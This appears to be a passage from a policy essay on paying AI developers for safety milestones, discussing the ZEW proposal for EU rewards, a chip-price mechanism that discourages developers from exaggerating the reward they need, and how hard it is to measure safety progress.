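A certificate suits this kind of promise unusually well, because a proof checker produces a clear result that neither side can easily dispute. The specification is the weak point. If the government fixes it years in advance, it may have promised to pay for a tool that meets every written limit and is still dangerous. If it keeps the right to change the specification, suppliers will again doubt that they will be paid. A reasonable compromise would be to invite people to look for gaps, allow changes for a fixed period, and then freeze the text. In the United States, agencies generally cannot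 promise money that Congress has not provided, so a large commitment would need its own funding law.

The ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, has proposed that the EU pay AI developers for reaching a series of safety milestones. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) argue that developers keep most of the profit from more capable AI but bear only part of the cost of its failures, and that EU programmes fund AI in general without rewarding safety. Under their proposal, the first developer to reach a milestone would receive a fixed payment, and the others could compete for the next. A milestone might require a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for it, along with good general performance, because a model that never answers is safe but useless.

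Milestone payments can be added to the supplier's condition. In the example, a guaranteed payment of $200 million would make up for the missing $667 million of private sales. In a race, however, only the first developer to reach the milestone is paid. If three developers each think they have an equal chance of being first, the reward has to be $600 million for its expected value to each of them to be $200 million.

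To set the rewards, the EU needs to know how much developers require, but developers have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues suggest asking a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the price they would pay for advanced computer chips. Each developer would then have to buy chips at the price named by another that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that overstated the reward it needed would be matched with one that has more expensive plans and values chips more highly, and would therefore pay too much for its chips.

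The method is clever, but it may not work well with so few leading developers. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers could coordinate their answers. A company might also accept a bad price on some chips if its answer could raise a reward worth hundreds of millions. Rehse and colleagues consider rough estimates good enough and would rather pay too much than too little, which is defensible if the milestone represents real progress.

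Measuring that progress is harder. Proponents would have testers try to make each model misbehave, and would judge general quality by public contests in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They consider such contests difficult to game, but a developer can enter many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and people may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. Paying for a proof about a narrow tool would avoid most of these problems. A sensible programme might start there, with one payment for a published specification that survives outside attack, another for a gate with a valid proof, and a third after a year of use without an unexplained breach.
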